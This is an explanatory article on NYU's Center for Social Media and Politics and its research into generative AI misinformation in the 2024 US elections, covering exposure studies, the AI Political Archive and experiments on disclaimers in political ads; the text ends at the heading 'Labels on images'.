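# NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics on generative AI and the 2024 elections

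## What is CSMaP, and what did its researchers first say about AI and the 2024 election?

The Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics is a research center at New York University (NYU) that studies how digital media affect political beliefs and behavior. Its abbreviation, CSMaP, comes from its name until January 2026, the Center for Social Media and Politics. The center grew out of a laboratory that started in 2012. It opened in October 2019 with $5 million from the Knight Foundation and a matching $5 million from the Charles Koch Foundation, according to the center's *NYU Launches Center for Social Media and Politics* (2019). Joshua Tucker and Jonathan Nagler have directed it since then, initially with Richard Bonneau. According to *Introducing the Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics*, the center changed its name because a growing share of its studies were not specifically about social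 media, and its researchers had begun to use language models as research tools, study the political consequences of people's interactions with AI, and test the models for political bias.

The center typically combines people's survey answers with records of their online activity, known as digital trace data, to compare what they believe with what they saw online. A survey alone can't show whether someone who believes a false claim saw it on social media. Sanderson, Nagler and Tucker's *2023 Year in Review* (2023) reports that in one year the center surveyed nearly 6,000 Americans in two such panels and collected more than a million of their Facebook posts and likes, along with data on 5.9 million YouTube videos. The center's main authors on AI and the 2024 election were Tucker, Zeve Sanderson and Solomon Messing. Tucker, a professor of politics, had studied elections in post-communist Europe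 before turning to social media. Sanderson was the center's founding executive director. Messing joined after running data science teams at the Pew Research Center and Twitter. Sanderson and Messing have since taken jobs at Google, which builds generative AI. The center's *People* page lists Sanderson as an alumnus now at Google, and Messing's *Bio* lists a post at Google DeepMind alongside the one at NYU.

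### The terms

Generative AI learns patterns from large quantities of existing material and uses them to produce new text, images, audio or video on request. In *Misinformation reloaded*, a commentary sceptical of the alarm about AI, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) accept that people can mistake the result for human work. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, writes text using a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of writing to predict how a passage continues. Other systems make pictures or copy voices.

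Synthetic content is anything that generative AI made or altered, whether or not anyone means to deceive with it. A deepfake is synthetic audio, image or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they never said or did. Fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest were deepfakes. The fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that circulated in 2023 was synthetic content but not a deepfake, because it showed no real person. Ordinary campaigning can also include synthetic content, such as an ad from a candidate for mayor of Toronto in which a constituent had three arms.

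People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. In July 2023 the center's researchers applied "deepfake" mainly to real videos doctored with AI "and other tools". One example was a clip edited to make Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, seem to slur her words. Fact-checkers often call such crude edits, which don't require AI, "cheapfakes".

Misinformation is false or misleading content. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads on purpose. A foreign agency that invents a story about a candidate is spreading disinformation, while a voter who believes the same story and shares it is spreading misinformation. Tucker did not distinguish between the two in 2023, but this makes little difference to the argument about cost because both spread through the same channels.

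### The alarm of 2023

On February 27, 2023, the day before Chicago's mayoral election, a new Twitter account posted a recording in which the candidate Paul Vallas seemed to downplay police killings. The recording was fake, probably made with AI voice-cloning software, and thousands of people saw the post before the account deleted it. Vallas lost a runoff in April, but Kahn (2023) reports in *Advanced A.I. like ChatGPT, DALL-E, and voice-cloning tech* that the recording did not significantly influence the result.

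Kahn's article appeared in Fortune on April 8. In it, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and NYU professor emeritus who does not belong to the center, said he found it hard to see how AI misinformation would not be "a major force in the next election". He granted that people could already write and post lies, but he saw a new danger in the volume and speed that AI allowed, and in the fluent prose that a propagandist could now produce in a foreign language. Marcus thought this would suit a state such as Russia, whose propaganda aims more to overwhelm its audience than to persuade it.

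On May 16 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the manipulation of voters was among "my areas of greatest concern", and added that an election was coming the next year and the models were getting better (CNN, 2023). He was answering a question about models that predict how people will answer surveys and so help an organization tune its messages to voters. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley published the question in *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing, Raises Concerns about Election Integrity* (2023). This is a somewhat different concern, about persuasion, and it applies even if every message is true.

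Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made the broadest forecast on June 26. He said at the Aspen Ideas Festival that the campaign would be "full, full of false information that anyone can generate" and that every side would use generative AI to harm its opponents, according to Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023). In a television interview the same day, he put much of the blame on social media companies, which were shrinking the teams that police their platforms. He said "the 2024 elections are going to be a mess", according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google CEO says 2024 elections 'will be a mess' because of AI*.

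None of the three estimated how many voters would see synthetic content or change their minds because of it. In a report that Fortune carried in December 2023, Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, said he was "completely terrified" and expected "a tsunami of misinformation", but acknowledged, "I can't prove that."

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Kahn in April that people had already written so much misinformation in recent presidential elections that language models might add nothing noticeable. He also thought deepfake video would be too poor to matter before 2028. He was more worried about voice clones, because a recording of a supposed private meeting could surface at a key moment and nobody outside the room could be sure it was false.

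In an October 2023 poll of 1,017 American adults, reported in AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), 58% were concerned that AI would increase the spread of false information during the campaign. Only 30% had ever used a chatbot or an image generator. Of those more familiar with the tools, 66% expected them to increase misinformation, compared with 51% of those less familiar.

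### Tucker's argument from cost

In July 2023, CSMaP's researchers joined those who were worried about generative AI. On July 7, Sanderson, Tucker, Messing and Nagler sent the White House a letter on its risks, which the center published as *White House OSTP Comments on AI* (2023). A week later, Tucker made the same case, partly in the same words, in an op-ed for The Hill, a political newspaper in Washington, headlined *AI could create a disinformation nightmare in the 2024 election*. He signed it as co-director of the center and as an adviser on geopolitical risk at Kroll, a consulting firm.

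The op-ed begins by noting that political misinformation is old and used to be expensive to spread. A person with a false story needed a printing press, and later access to a newspaper, radio station or television channel. Social media let anyone post a story for free that might reach millions of people. A story that reached that many could earn its author money, and the author's own contacts would see even one that didn't spread.

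Social media had made misinformation easier to spread, but somebody still had to write the story or doctor the photograph. Tucker argued that generative AI removed that need. Within about six months it had become able to write good text and make good images, and video was probably close behind. Misinformation was now easier both to produce and to spread, and Tucker held that "exactly this combination" should worry everyone.

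The reasoning is economic, and the White House letter gives an example. In 2016, a group of teenagers in Macedonia ran a network of fake news sites and social media accounts aimed at American readers. Distribution cost them almost nothing, but the time the work took limited how much they could publish. A language model reduces that time. If a viral story still earns as much but takes almost no time to write, the same teenagers can publish far more, and people who would never have bothered now have a reason to try.

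Tucker then concluded that AI images may be an easier problem than text. Before a platform removes a false article, shows it to fewer people or attaches a warning to it, a person or algorithm must decide what is true, and that decision starts a political fight. With an AI image, the software that makes it can add a watermark or metadata, which is information in the file about its origin. If the mark is hard to remove, a platform or search engine can read it and label the image automatically. Nobody has to decide whether the image is truthful, because the label covers only its provenance, meaning how it was made.

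Metadata does not stay with text, however, when a reader copies a paragraph from a chatbot and pastes it elsewhere. Platforms would therefore have to rely on other AI systems to guess which passages a machine had written, and Tucker expected this to lead to errors and accusations of bias. Kahn wrote that spring that OpenAI's free detector worked in only about a third of cases.

The plan for images also had a weakness, which appears in the White House letter but not in the op-ed. Marking images at the source depends on the cooperation of the companies that make the software. Earlier in 2023, Meta had released a language model that anyone could run on their own computer without restrictions, and the letter concluded that the government might need stricter rules on who can build and operate such systems. A user with full control of the software can leave the mark off. People who most want to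 deceive are the most likely to do this, so the scheme would label honest users' pictures and miss the deceptive ones.

The two texts also differ on whether labels could avoid political disputes. In the letter, the authors hoped that simply stating what is and isn't AI-generated would avoid the disagreements over truth that had made earlier efforts against misinformation so partisan. In the op-ed, Tucker expected decisions about how to use the new tools to be "just as politically charged" as the content itself.

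Tucker added that falsehoods still spread through social media platforms, whether people or AI produce them. The outcome in 2024 would therefore depend on the choices of a few companies with very large audiences, he argued, and the public needed to know what those companies were doing. He pointed to the European Union's Digital Services Act, under which some platforms already reported on how they handled false content. He was also concerned that if good detection tools became expensive, new social media companies might be unable to afford them, and the large platforms would face less competition.

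The letter describes a danger that the op-ed leaves out. A flood of synthetic content could reduce people's trust in real content and make it easier for anyone to dismiss true evidence as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. The letter cites Elon Musk's claim, in a lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving technology, that some of his own past statements could be deepfakes. It also describes a hypothetical Election Day on which images of shredded ballots circulate, prominent politicians share them and call their supporters to the polling places, and violence follows. The ability to mass-produce content at low cost hardly matters in that scenario, because it requires only one convincing picture, which Photoshop could have supplied years earlier, and a politician with a large following.

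### From production to belief

Cheaper production can change an election only if people use the tools to make more falsehoods or better ones, voters see them, some of those voters believe them, and the belief changes how they vote or whether they vote at all. In the op-ed, Tucker makes a good case for the first step but skips the others. The gap is clearest in the claim that social media let anyone reach millions at no cost, which Tucker qualified with "at least in theory". Being able to post for free doesn't guarantee an audience, and a thousand extra false stories may compete for the same few minutes of a reader's attention.

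Simon, Altay and Mercier pressed this objection later in 2023. They cited the op-ed as an example of two common fears, that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation and that it would increase its quality. They replied that misinformation is limited by people's appetite for it and the attention they have to give. The op-ed fits the first fear better than the second. It mentions high-quality text and images, but its argument is about price, and Tucker never claims that AI-generated misinformation is more persuasive than misinformation made by people.

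The omission is odd given what the center already knew. The original laboratory found early on that only a small percentage of Americans shared links to fake news sites on Facebook during the 2016 campaign, and that people over 65 were disproportionately likely to do so. Tucker, by his own summary in *Commentary*, a list of his public writing, argued in October 2020 that Russian troll accounts had probably had little effect on the 2016 result because they produced a tiny share of campaign content and the electorate was already highly polarized. In 2023 the center published a study of Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter. According to a summary by Sanderson and colleagues, the study found that most voters had little or no direct exposure to the Russian campaign and that those who did see it showed no measurable change in attitudes or voting.

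These findings do not refute the op-ed, because they concern falsehoods that people wrote by hand. Tucker could have answered that AI would produce so many more falsehoods, or such different ones, that the old pattern would no longer hold. But that answer needs an argument about audiences instead of costs, which the op-ed does not contain. Tucker, Sanderson and Messing considered audiences six months later, in Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics*, and reached a much more sceptical view.

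## Why did they doubt that AI misinformation would swing votes, and what could have proved them wrong?

By January 2024, some commentators expected AI to flood the year's elections with misinformation, while others expected more misinformation but little effect. Sanderson, Messing and Tucker argued in their Brookings article that both sides might be right. Research on social media gave them three reasons to think many of the fears were overblown: false news is a small part of what people see, a small minority of users see most of it, and most voters have picked a side long before election day. The data for these findings predate ChatGPT, so they show how people reacted to misinformation made by other people. The article therefore also lists three ways AI could break the pattern.

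### How much false news people see

Most of what Americans watch and read is not news. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) combined audience data for television, computers and phones from 2016 to 2018. The average adult spent about 460 minutes a day on media, and news took up at most 14.2% of that time. People watched 54 minutes of television news a day and spent less than 10 minutes on news online. The Brookings article gives matching figures of 7.5 hours and 14%, but it leaves out the most relevant one, which is that websites known for fake, deceptive or hyperpartisan news accounted for 0.15% of the daily total, or about 40 seconds.

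News is also a small share of what people see on Facebook. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) had data on every active adult user in the United States for *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. News made up 6.7% of what the median user saw in the summer of 2020, which fits the article's "less than 7%".

Sanderson, Messing and Tucker also write that 89% of the news links people viewed on Facebook came from credible sources, citing a 2021 study from their own center. That is close to the roughly 88% implied by *Cracking Open the News Feed* (Guess, Aslett and colleagues, 2021), which found that users viewed articles from credible publishers over 7.5 times as often as articles from low-credibility ones. However, Facebook's dataset left out links that fewer than 100 people had shared publicly, and people are more likely to share fake news publicly than other links.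 *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared the dataset with a representative panel of web users for December 2018. Fake news sites received about a fifth of all clicks on news in Facebook's data, but less than a tenth in the panel. The comparison covers clicks rather than views, but if the same bias affects both, the true share of credible news was higher than 89%, which would strengthen the case for doubting that AI misinformation would swing votes.

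### Who sees it, and whether it changes votes

An average of 40 seconds a day could still include a group of people who see false news constantly. The Brookings article cites a study of Twitter in 2016, by Grinberg and colleagues, in which 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news. It also cites *Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019), the center's early study of sharing on Facebook. Of 1,191 users who let the researchers see their profiles, 91.5% shared no article from a fake news site during the 2016 campaign. These sharing data are weaker evidence about exposure, because a person who never shares false stories may still see many of them, and the researchers had no access to anyone's feed. More than half of the Facebook users surveyed also provided no usable data.

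The center's study of Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), measures exposure more directly and connects it to votes. The Internet Research Agency, which was closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. The study covers 1,496 Twitter users who answered surveys between April and October 2016 and reported after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts from every account these people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and used Twitter's own lists to find those from Russian accounts. They counted a post as an exposure if it could have appeared in a person's feed, because they couldn't tell which posts the person read.

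1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of these posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favored Trump. In the last month before the election, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Sanderson, Messing and Tucker repeat the 25 to 1 ratio of news posts to Russian posts without mentioning that it covers only that month, when the Russian accounts were most active.

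Eady and colleagues compared each person's preference between Hillary Clinton and Trump in April with that person's later vote, then estimated how the votes would have differed if nobody had been exposed to the Russian posts. They estimated that exposure lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. The result is indistinguishable from zero, although the top of the range is about as large as Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points. But the estimate applies to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults, and Clinton would also have needed to win other states where the margin was larger.

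The study has limits that matter for AI. It was not an experiment, and the Russian accounts may have targeted particular kinds of people. It covers one platform and leaves out images and videos, which generative AI has made much easier to fake.

The third reason for doubt, that most voters have already chosen a side, has the least direct support. The Brookings article offers its own guess that 90% of Americans probably already knew which party's presidential candidate they would vote for in 2024. It also cites experiments that changed what people saw on Facebook during the 2020 campaign, such as the one by Nyhan and colleagues. For three months, the researchers reduced the content that some of 23,377 users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics to 36% of what they saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The change also reduced how much they saw from sources that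 repeatedly posted misinformation. Neither their opinions of the candidates nor their belief in false claims changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out all but small effects. The experiment shows that attitudes were hard to move during a polarized campaign, but it did not isolate the effect of misinformation.

### Who believes it

Someone who sees a false story may not believe it. In September 2024, eight months after the article, Tokita, Aslett and colleagues, including Sanderson and Tucker, published *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, which estimates how many people both see false stories and are likely to believe them. They selected popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites between November 2019 and February 2020, and six professional fact-checkers rated each one. The final sample had 139 articles, 37 of them false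 or misleading. Within 48 hours of each article's publication, about 90 Americans also judged whether it was true.

Separately, the researchers tracked who had tweeted each article and estimated the politics of those users' followers. They then calculated the number of likely believers for each article:

r = Σ xᵢpᵢ

Here xᵢ is the number of people in ideological group i who could have seen the article, and pᵢ is the share of that group in the survey who believed it. If 100 liberals and 100 conservatives could have seen an article, and 40% of liberals and 10% of conservatives in the survey believed it, the formula gives 40 + 10 = 50 likely believers.

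The 37 false articles had 16.5 million potential exposures, 5.8 million of them to people likely to believe the story. The 102 true articles had 492 million potential exposures, 375 million of them to people likely to believe the story. The second figure for true articles is about 65 times the one for false articles, partly because the sample had more true articles. Per article, the ratio is about 23 to 1, mostly because the average true article had about 11 times as many potential exposures as the average false one. It was only about twice as likely to be believed.

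The results support the idea that demand limits misinformation. People across the political spectrum could have seen the false stories, but those likely to believe them were more extreme and tended to believe stories that suited their own side. But in about 35% of exposures, the person who saw the false story was likely to believe it. False stories had few believers mainly because few people saw them. The survey results suggest that if AI gave false stories a much larger audience, many of the new readers would believe them.

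The surveys also measured only whether people thought a story was true, and a committed partisan can believe a new story about an opponent without changing their vote. Tokita and colleagues assumed that everyone who followed someone who tweeted an article eventually saw it, so their totals are upper limits on exposure.

### What a count of fake news sites leaves out

Many of these studies classify a story by its publisher. They count articles from listed fake news sites as false, and newspaper articles as credible even if the headline misleads. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses false or misleading information from generally reliable outlets. They also note that television news can misinform through selective attention, framing and spin. One of them, the economist David Rothschild, told the news site Inverse that anyone worried about misinformation should look at "various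 forms of untruthfulness that occurs in the mainstream", where most people get their news.

This objection weakens the claim that Americans see little misinformation. Even if 89% of the news links people view come from credible publishers, the stories are not necessarily accurate. A slightly misleading report seen by millions could do more harm than a fabricated one read by a few thousand. But it is less clear that the objection means AI is more dangerous. If ordinary news coverage is the main source of false beliefs, cheaper fakes from obscure websites add little to the problem unless newspapers and television channels pick them up.

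A second gap, which matters more for AI, is that counts of links leave out false content posted without one, such as a picture or recording uploaded directly to a social network. Allen and colleagues say that their method cannot properly classify this material outside YouTube. Tokita and colleagues had fact-checkers rate each article separately, which deals with the problem of misleading stories from mainstream outlets. But their study also followed links, so a deepfake in a social media post would not appear in either study.

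### More fakes and better fakes

The first difference AI could make, according to the Brookings article, is to make misinformation more common and more persuasive. Hardly anyone sees most false stories, but a few "win the lottery" and spread across the media. Each additional fake raises the chance that one will spread, because "if you buy enough lottery tickets, you're going to win eventually". This extends Tucker's 2023 argument about cost by explaining how cheap production could lead to wide exposure even if nearly every fake fails.

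The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each fake has a chance p of breaking through, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n fakes breaks through is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100,000, a propagandist with 1,000 fakes has about a 1% chance that at least one breaks through. With 100,000 fakes, the chance is about 63%.

However, fakes may compete for a fixed amount of public attention. If so, making 100 times as many divides each one's chance by 100, and the propagandist's overall chance returns to about 1%.

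| Number of fakes | Chance for each fake | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1% |
| 100,000, with no competition | 1 in 100,000 | about 63% |
| 100,000, with some competition | 1 in 1 million | about 10% |
| 100,000, with fixed total attention | 1 in 10 million | about 1% |

The argument therefore depends on how strongly fakes compete with each other, which the article does not discuss. The objection from Simon, Altay and Mercier that people's attention is limited corresponds to the last row. That row may understate the propagandist's chances, since a fake also competes with true news and entertainment and could take attention from them. A fake can also become famous without persuading anyone, for example because journalists expose it.

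Improving the quality of misinformation could matter even if increasing its quantity doesn't. AI could remove the grammatical errors that used to give foreign propaganda away and tailor each message to its reader. In the formula from Tokita and colleagues, this would raise the share of people who believe a story they see. Sanderson, Messing and Tucker thought both ideas had "intuitive appeal" but that researchers still had to test them. In particular, they wanted to know whether AI misinformation persuades people more when it is highly personalized or comes as video. Clear evidence that it does would have undermined their use of the older studies, which mostly concern text.

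### TikTok and the people outside partisan networks

The second possibility involves how platforms choose what to show. On Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, people had mostly seen posts from accounts they followed or posts their contacts shared. People tend to follow others like themselves, so a false story usually reached those who already agreed with it. TikTok's "For You" page instead recommends videos from accounts users don't follow. An AI-made video could therefore reach people who would never have seen it through their own networks, including some who were undecided.

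TikTok's users are also younger, and they may be less interested in politics than Twitter's. According to the Brookings article, older people are more likely to share misinformation, but younger people are more likely to believe it. The older platforms had begun to copy TikTok by recommending more posts from strangers, so the change would not be limited to TikTok.

This argument is a reason to question the evidence on how concentrated exposure is. Eady and colleagues found that Russian posts mostly reached committed Republicans, but they studied feeds built from the accounts people followed. They warned that the relationship between exposure and votes could well be different if other people had seen the posts. Their findings therefore don't establish what would happen on a platform that showed the same posts to undecided voters.

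But older networks may not have protected undecided voters as much as the argument assumes. Nyhan and colleagues found that the median Facebook user got only about half of all content from politically like-minded sources. Tokita and colleagues found that most Twitter users who could have seen the false articles they studied were not politically extreme, but that the moderates were less likely to believe them. If this holds on TikTok, showing false videos to more moderates would produce fewer believers than the larger audience suggests. Tokita and colleagues caution that their assumption about followers probably exaggerates how much people saw from the other side, and that their method may not work for TikTok.

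Finding out whether AI misinformation swung votes would require knowing who saw which videos. Sanderson, Messing and Tucker urged Congress to pass the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would make platforms share data with independent researchers. They added that researchers would also need experiments to find out whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

### Loss of trust and the liar's dividend

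AI could also do harm without deceiving anyone. News reports about deepfakes might convince people that fakes are everywhere and lead them to stop trusting real reporting. The Brookings article cites a poll in which 53% of Americans believed AI misinformation would affect who won the 2024 presidential election, although there was no evidence for this yet. Eady and colleagues had raised a similar possibility about Russia, whose social media campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked.

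The liar's dividend, a term from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, is a more specific form of this harm. Some of the January 6, 2021 Capitol rioters had already suggested in court that AI might have generated the video evidence against them. Sanderson, Messing and Tucker imagined a 2024 candidate who is caught on video with an open microphone and claims that the footage is fake. Voters would not have the procedures that courts have for testing such a claim.

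Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, describe five experiments on whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Between 2020 and 2022, they showed more than 15,000 American adults news of real scandals involving politicians of both parties, such as offensive remarks about race or gender. Some people read a transcript and others watched a video. Some then saw a false response in which the politician called the story misleading or a deepfake and said that nobody could know what was true with so much misinformation around. Others saw an apology, a simple denial or no response.

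Falsely calling a scandal misinformation helped politicians when people had read about the scandal. In one of the studies, 44% of those who had only read about it said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also saw the claim of misinformation. The claim also worked on supporters of the opposing party, and it helped politicians more than silence or an apology did. For scandals on video, however, the researchers found no benefit in most cases.

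These results only partly support the concern about AI. The benefit was clear for written reports, which politicians could call false long before deepfakes existed. It mostly disappeared for video, the kind of evidence in the article's open microphone example. The claims also did not reduce trust in the media. However, the experiments took place before most people had used generative AI, and the last of them suggested that false claims about video could become more effective as people learn more about deepfakes. Repeating the video experiments with a public that knew AI well would have been a good test of the warning.

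### Close elections

In a footnote, the Brookings article adds that something with no effect on the vast majority of people can still decide an evenly split election. Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin in 2016 would have disappeared if about 4 in every 1,000 voters had switched from him to Clinton, because each switch narrows the gap by two votes.

Studies like those the article relies on can't detect effects that small. The interval for votes in the study by Eady and colleagues is almost 2 points wide. Such a study can show that a propaganda campaign probably didn't move many votes, but it can't rule out a shift of a few voters in a thousand. The footnote applies equally to a television ad or a candidate's gaffe, so a narrow result in 2024 would not have counted against the doubts about AI misinformation. Stronger evidence would have been a fake that reached many undecided voters in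 a decisive state, and a credible estimate that it changed more votes than the margin of victory there.

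## What did their archive and labelling experiments find?

On July 8, 2024, CSMaP and two partners launched the AI Political Archive, a public collection of AI uses in that year's US campaigns. Researchers needed to know what campaigns and their supporters were making with AI before they could find a fake that changed votes. The center wrote in *Launching the AI Political Archive* (2024) that most news coverage had focused on the threat of mass-produced disinformation, but that only a few examples had appeared so far, and people had quickly spotted and debunked them.

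One partner was the Center on Technology Policy (CTP), a research group that moved from the University of North Carolina to NYU that year. Its director, Scott Babwah Brennen, told Politico that the bigger concern was state and local races, which get much less attention than national ones. The archive therefore concentrated on those races, and it included harmless uses of AI as well as deepfakes. The other partner was the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), whose members run campaigns. Julie Sweet, speaking for the foundation, told Politico that a comprehensive record would build trust in the technology and in the industry.

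### How the researchers looked for examples

The archive took material from consultants who sent in their own work, members of the public who sent in things they had seen, and researchers who searched for it. The consultants' contributions were supposed to make the archive unusual. In the AAPC Foundation's *Academics and Political Consultants Team Up to Launch Groundbreaking Tool* (2024), the partners promised access to content from the people creating it. Researchers would check each entry and tag it by type of media, level of campaign and type of disclosure.

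Very few consultants sent anything. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) suggest in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working* that consultants may have been reluctant to admit using AI because most voters dislike it. Many consultants also have reservations about using AI. In a survey reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic ones said it would be ethical to make an entire ad with AI without telling the public. With disclosure, the figures rose to 68% and 56%.

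The wording of the request may also have discouraged some kinds of entry. The AAPC asked its members in its *October 17 2024 advocacy news* (2024), "Do you have an AI success story?" A firm that had used AI to save time on a video might respond to that, but one that had faked an opponent's voice probably would not.

NYU research assistants ended up doing most of the collecting. They searched Meta's Ad Library and Google's Ads Transparency Center, where anyone can look up political ads the companies have carried. Both companies require some political advertisers to disclose that they used digital tools to create an ad, and the disclosure appears beside it as a small gray line reading "digitally created". The assistants tried to export the ads and search for those words, but the exported data didn't include the label, so they had to look through the ads one at a time.

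### What the 71 examples can show

The archive contained 71 examples. Many were already national news, such as Donald Trump's largely satirical AI images and a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice. Others came from the smaller races the project had set out to cover. County and state campaigns disclosed using digital tools in video ads on Meta's platforms. A congressional candidate used AI to put different scenes into a video. A candidate for governor created deceptively altered images, a political action committee put a deepfake in an attack ad on X, and someone reportedly used a language model to draft a voter pamphlet.

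Other groups also found few cases. Wired, Rest of World and the German Marshall Fund kept lists of AI content in elections, and Brennen and colleagues counted fewer than 100 examples in most of these lists a few months after the vote. A team at Purdue University had just under 500, but it included posts by ordinary users as well as campaign material, and its examples went back to 2017.

The archive's 71 examples are those the researchers could find, so the count may differ greatly from how much campaigns used AI. An example could reach the archive if a journalist noticed it, the advertiser disclosed it, or somebody sent it in. The archive would probably miss a campaign that wrote its fundraising emails with a chatbot and told nobody, or an undisclosed deepfake in a county race with no local newspaper. The count would be low whether campaigns rarely used AI or often used it without disclosing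 it.

Automated searches suggest that hand searches miss a great deal. *Synthetic politics* describes a large set of posts on X about the 2024 presidential election, in which a detection system classified about 12% of the shared images as AI-generated. About 10% of users accounted for 80% of the shares of those images. The 12% figure depends on the detector, because a small error rate on real photographs can add up when most pictures are real. In a hypothetical set where 5% of the images are AI-generated, a detector that catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 8% of the real ones would also report about 12%. The estimate includes jokes and fan art as well as deception, and it covers what people shared, not what they saw.

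Brennen and colleagues saw little sign in their entries that AI was widely used to deceive voters. They acknowledged that the archive is weak evidence on this point, because people who set out to deceive have the most reason to avoid disclosure. They thought the early predictions of disaster had been wrong, but they also rejected the claim that 2024 had been the AI election "that wasn't", because too little data existed to support either conclusion.

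### A yes-or-no field for AI

Brennen and colleagues proposed a small remedy, a yes-or-no field showing whether an ad contains synthetic content. Meta and Google already collect disclosures about AI, but in March 2025 the spreadsheet of political ads that Meta lets people download had no column for them. The researchers expected little from Congress, so they suggested that states require platforms to publish the information in machine-readable form, or create public archives of digital political ads.

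Such a field would let a researcher find every disclosed ad in minutes and compare parties, states and levels of office. If the spreadsheet also showed how widely each ad ran, the researcher could make a first estimate of exposure, which isn't possible from a list of examples.

The field would still depend on advertisers telling the truth. An AI-made sunset and a faked confession would get the same "yes". The field would cover only paid ads on the platforms that adopted it, so it would have missed the Biden robocall and Trump's posts. Brookings' *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI*, published before the election, proposed broader coverage. It recommended that federal and state governments publish archives of political ads from many kinds of media, and that the Federal Election Commission make campaigns report what their vendors spend on advertising.

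### Disclaimers on campaign ads

By October 2024 about two dozen states had regulated AI in political ads, mostly by requiring a disclaimer. CTP ran an experiment on how voters react to these disclaimers. Brennen and three co-authors showed ads by fictional candidates to more than 1,000 people, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Brennen explained the design in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Each participant saw two ads for county commission races in real districts. Each candidate appeared to be a Republican, a Democrat or neither, and each ad carried Michigan's disclaimer, Florida's or none. Participants then rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness and the ad's accuracy, and said whether they would share, like or flag it.

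Michigan's disclaimer says that the video was "manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct that did not occur. It addresses the video's veracity and doesn't mention AI. Florida's addresses provenance, saying that the video was made "in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence". Michigan requires its disclaimer only on deceptive uses of AI, while Florida requires one on all uses. Viewers who saw the Michigan disclaimer tended to guess that the video was made with ordinary video editing, as did people who saw no disclaimer.

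The disclaimers made participants rate the candidate who ran the ad as less trustworthy and less appealing. Ratings dropped when the candidate belonged to the participant's own party or to no party. They dropped little for candidates from the other party, which Brennen attributes to participants having already rated them so low. He added that campaign ads rarely persuade the other side but can encourage a party's own supporters to donate and vote, so a drop in ratings among those supporters could matter more than its size suggests.

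Brennen called the effects "honestly pretty small", partly because many people did not notice the disclaimer. As many as 37% of participants did not recall any language about AI, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. If a disclaimer affects only the people who notice it, its effect on the other 63% would be about 1.6 times the average. Larger text would then increase the average penalty because more people would notice it.

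In attack ads, the disclaimer lowered participants' ratings of the attacker but did not change their ratings of the target, which the researchers had not expected. Without a disclaimer, participants rated the two about equally. If the disclaimer had led viewers to reject the accusation, the target's ratings might have risen. Viewers seem instead to have blamed the attacker for using AI.

The candidates in the experiment were invented, so participants knew nothing about them beyond the ad. Voters know far more about a presidential candidate, so a label in small text would probably change their opinion less. The experiment is closer to the local races that the archive was meant to cover, where voters may get most of what they know about a candidate from an ad.

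Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes a later experiment by the AAPC Foundation. The foundation made two versions of an ad for a fictional mayoral candidate, using the same script for both and AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions in one. Different groups saw each version with or without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment by moment. When the disclaimer appeared, approval fell sharply, even for the ad that contained no AI, while attention to the ad rose. The disclaimer reduced trust when it was in large type, and many viewers missed it when it was in small type.

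The foundation represents people who would prefer to avoid such disclaimers. The disclaimer it tested also puts "manipulated" and "artificial intelligence" in one sentence, so the experiment can't separate the reaction to AI from the reaction to an accusation of trickery. But its main result agrees with CTP's. Both imply that honest disclosure hurts a campaign, which gives it a reason to avoid AI or to use it without disclosing it. If more campaigns don't disclose their use of AI, an archive built from disclosures will miss more of it.

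Participants in CTP's study still wanted more disclosure. They preferred a rule that covers every use of AI in political ads, and they gave the least support to one that covers only deceptive uses, the approach most states had chosen.

### Labels on images

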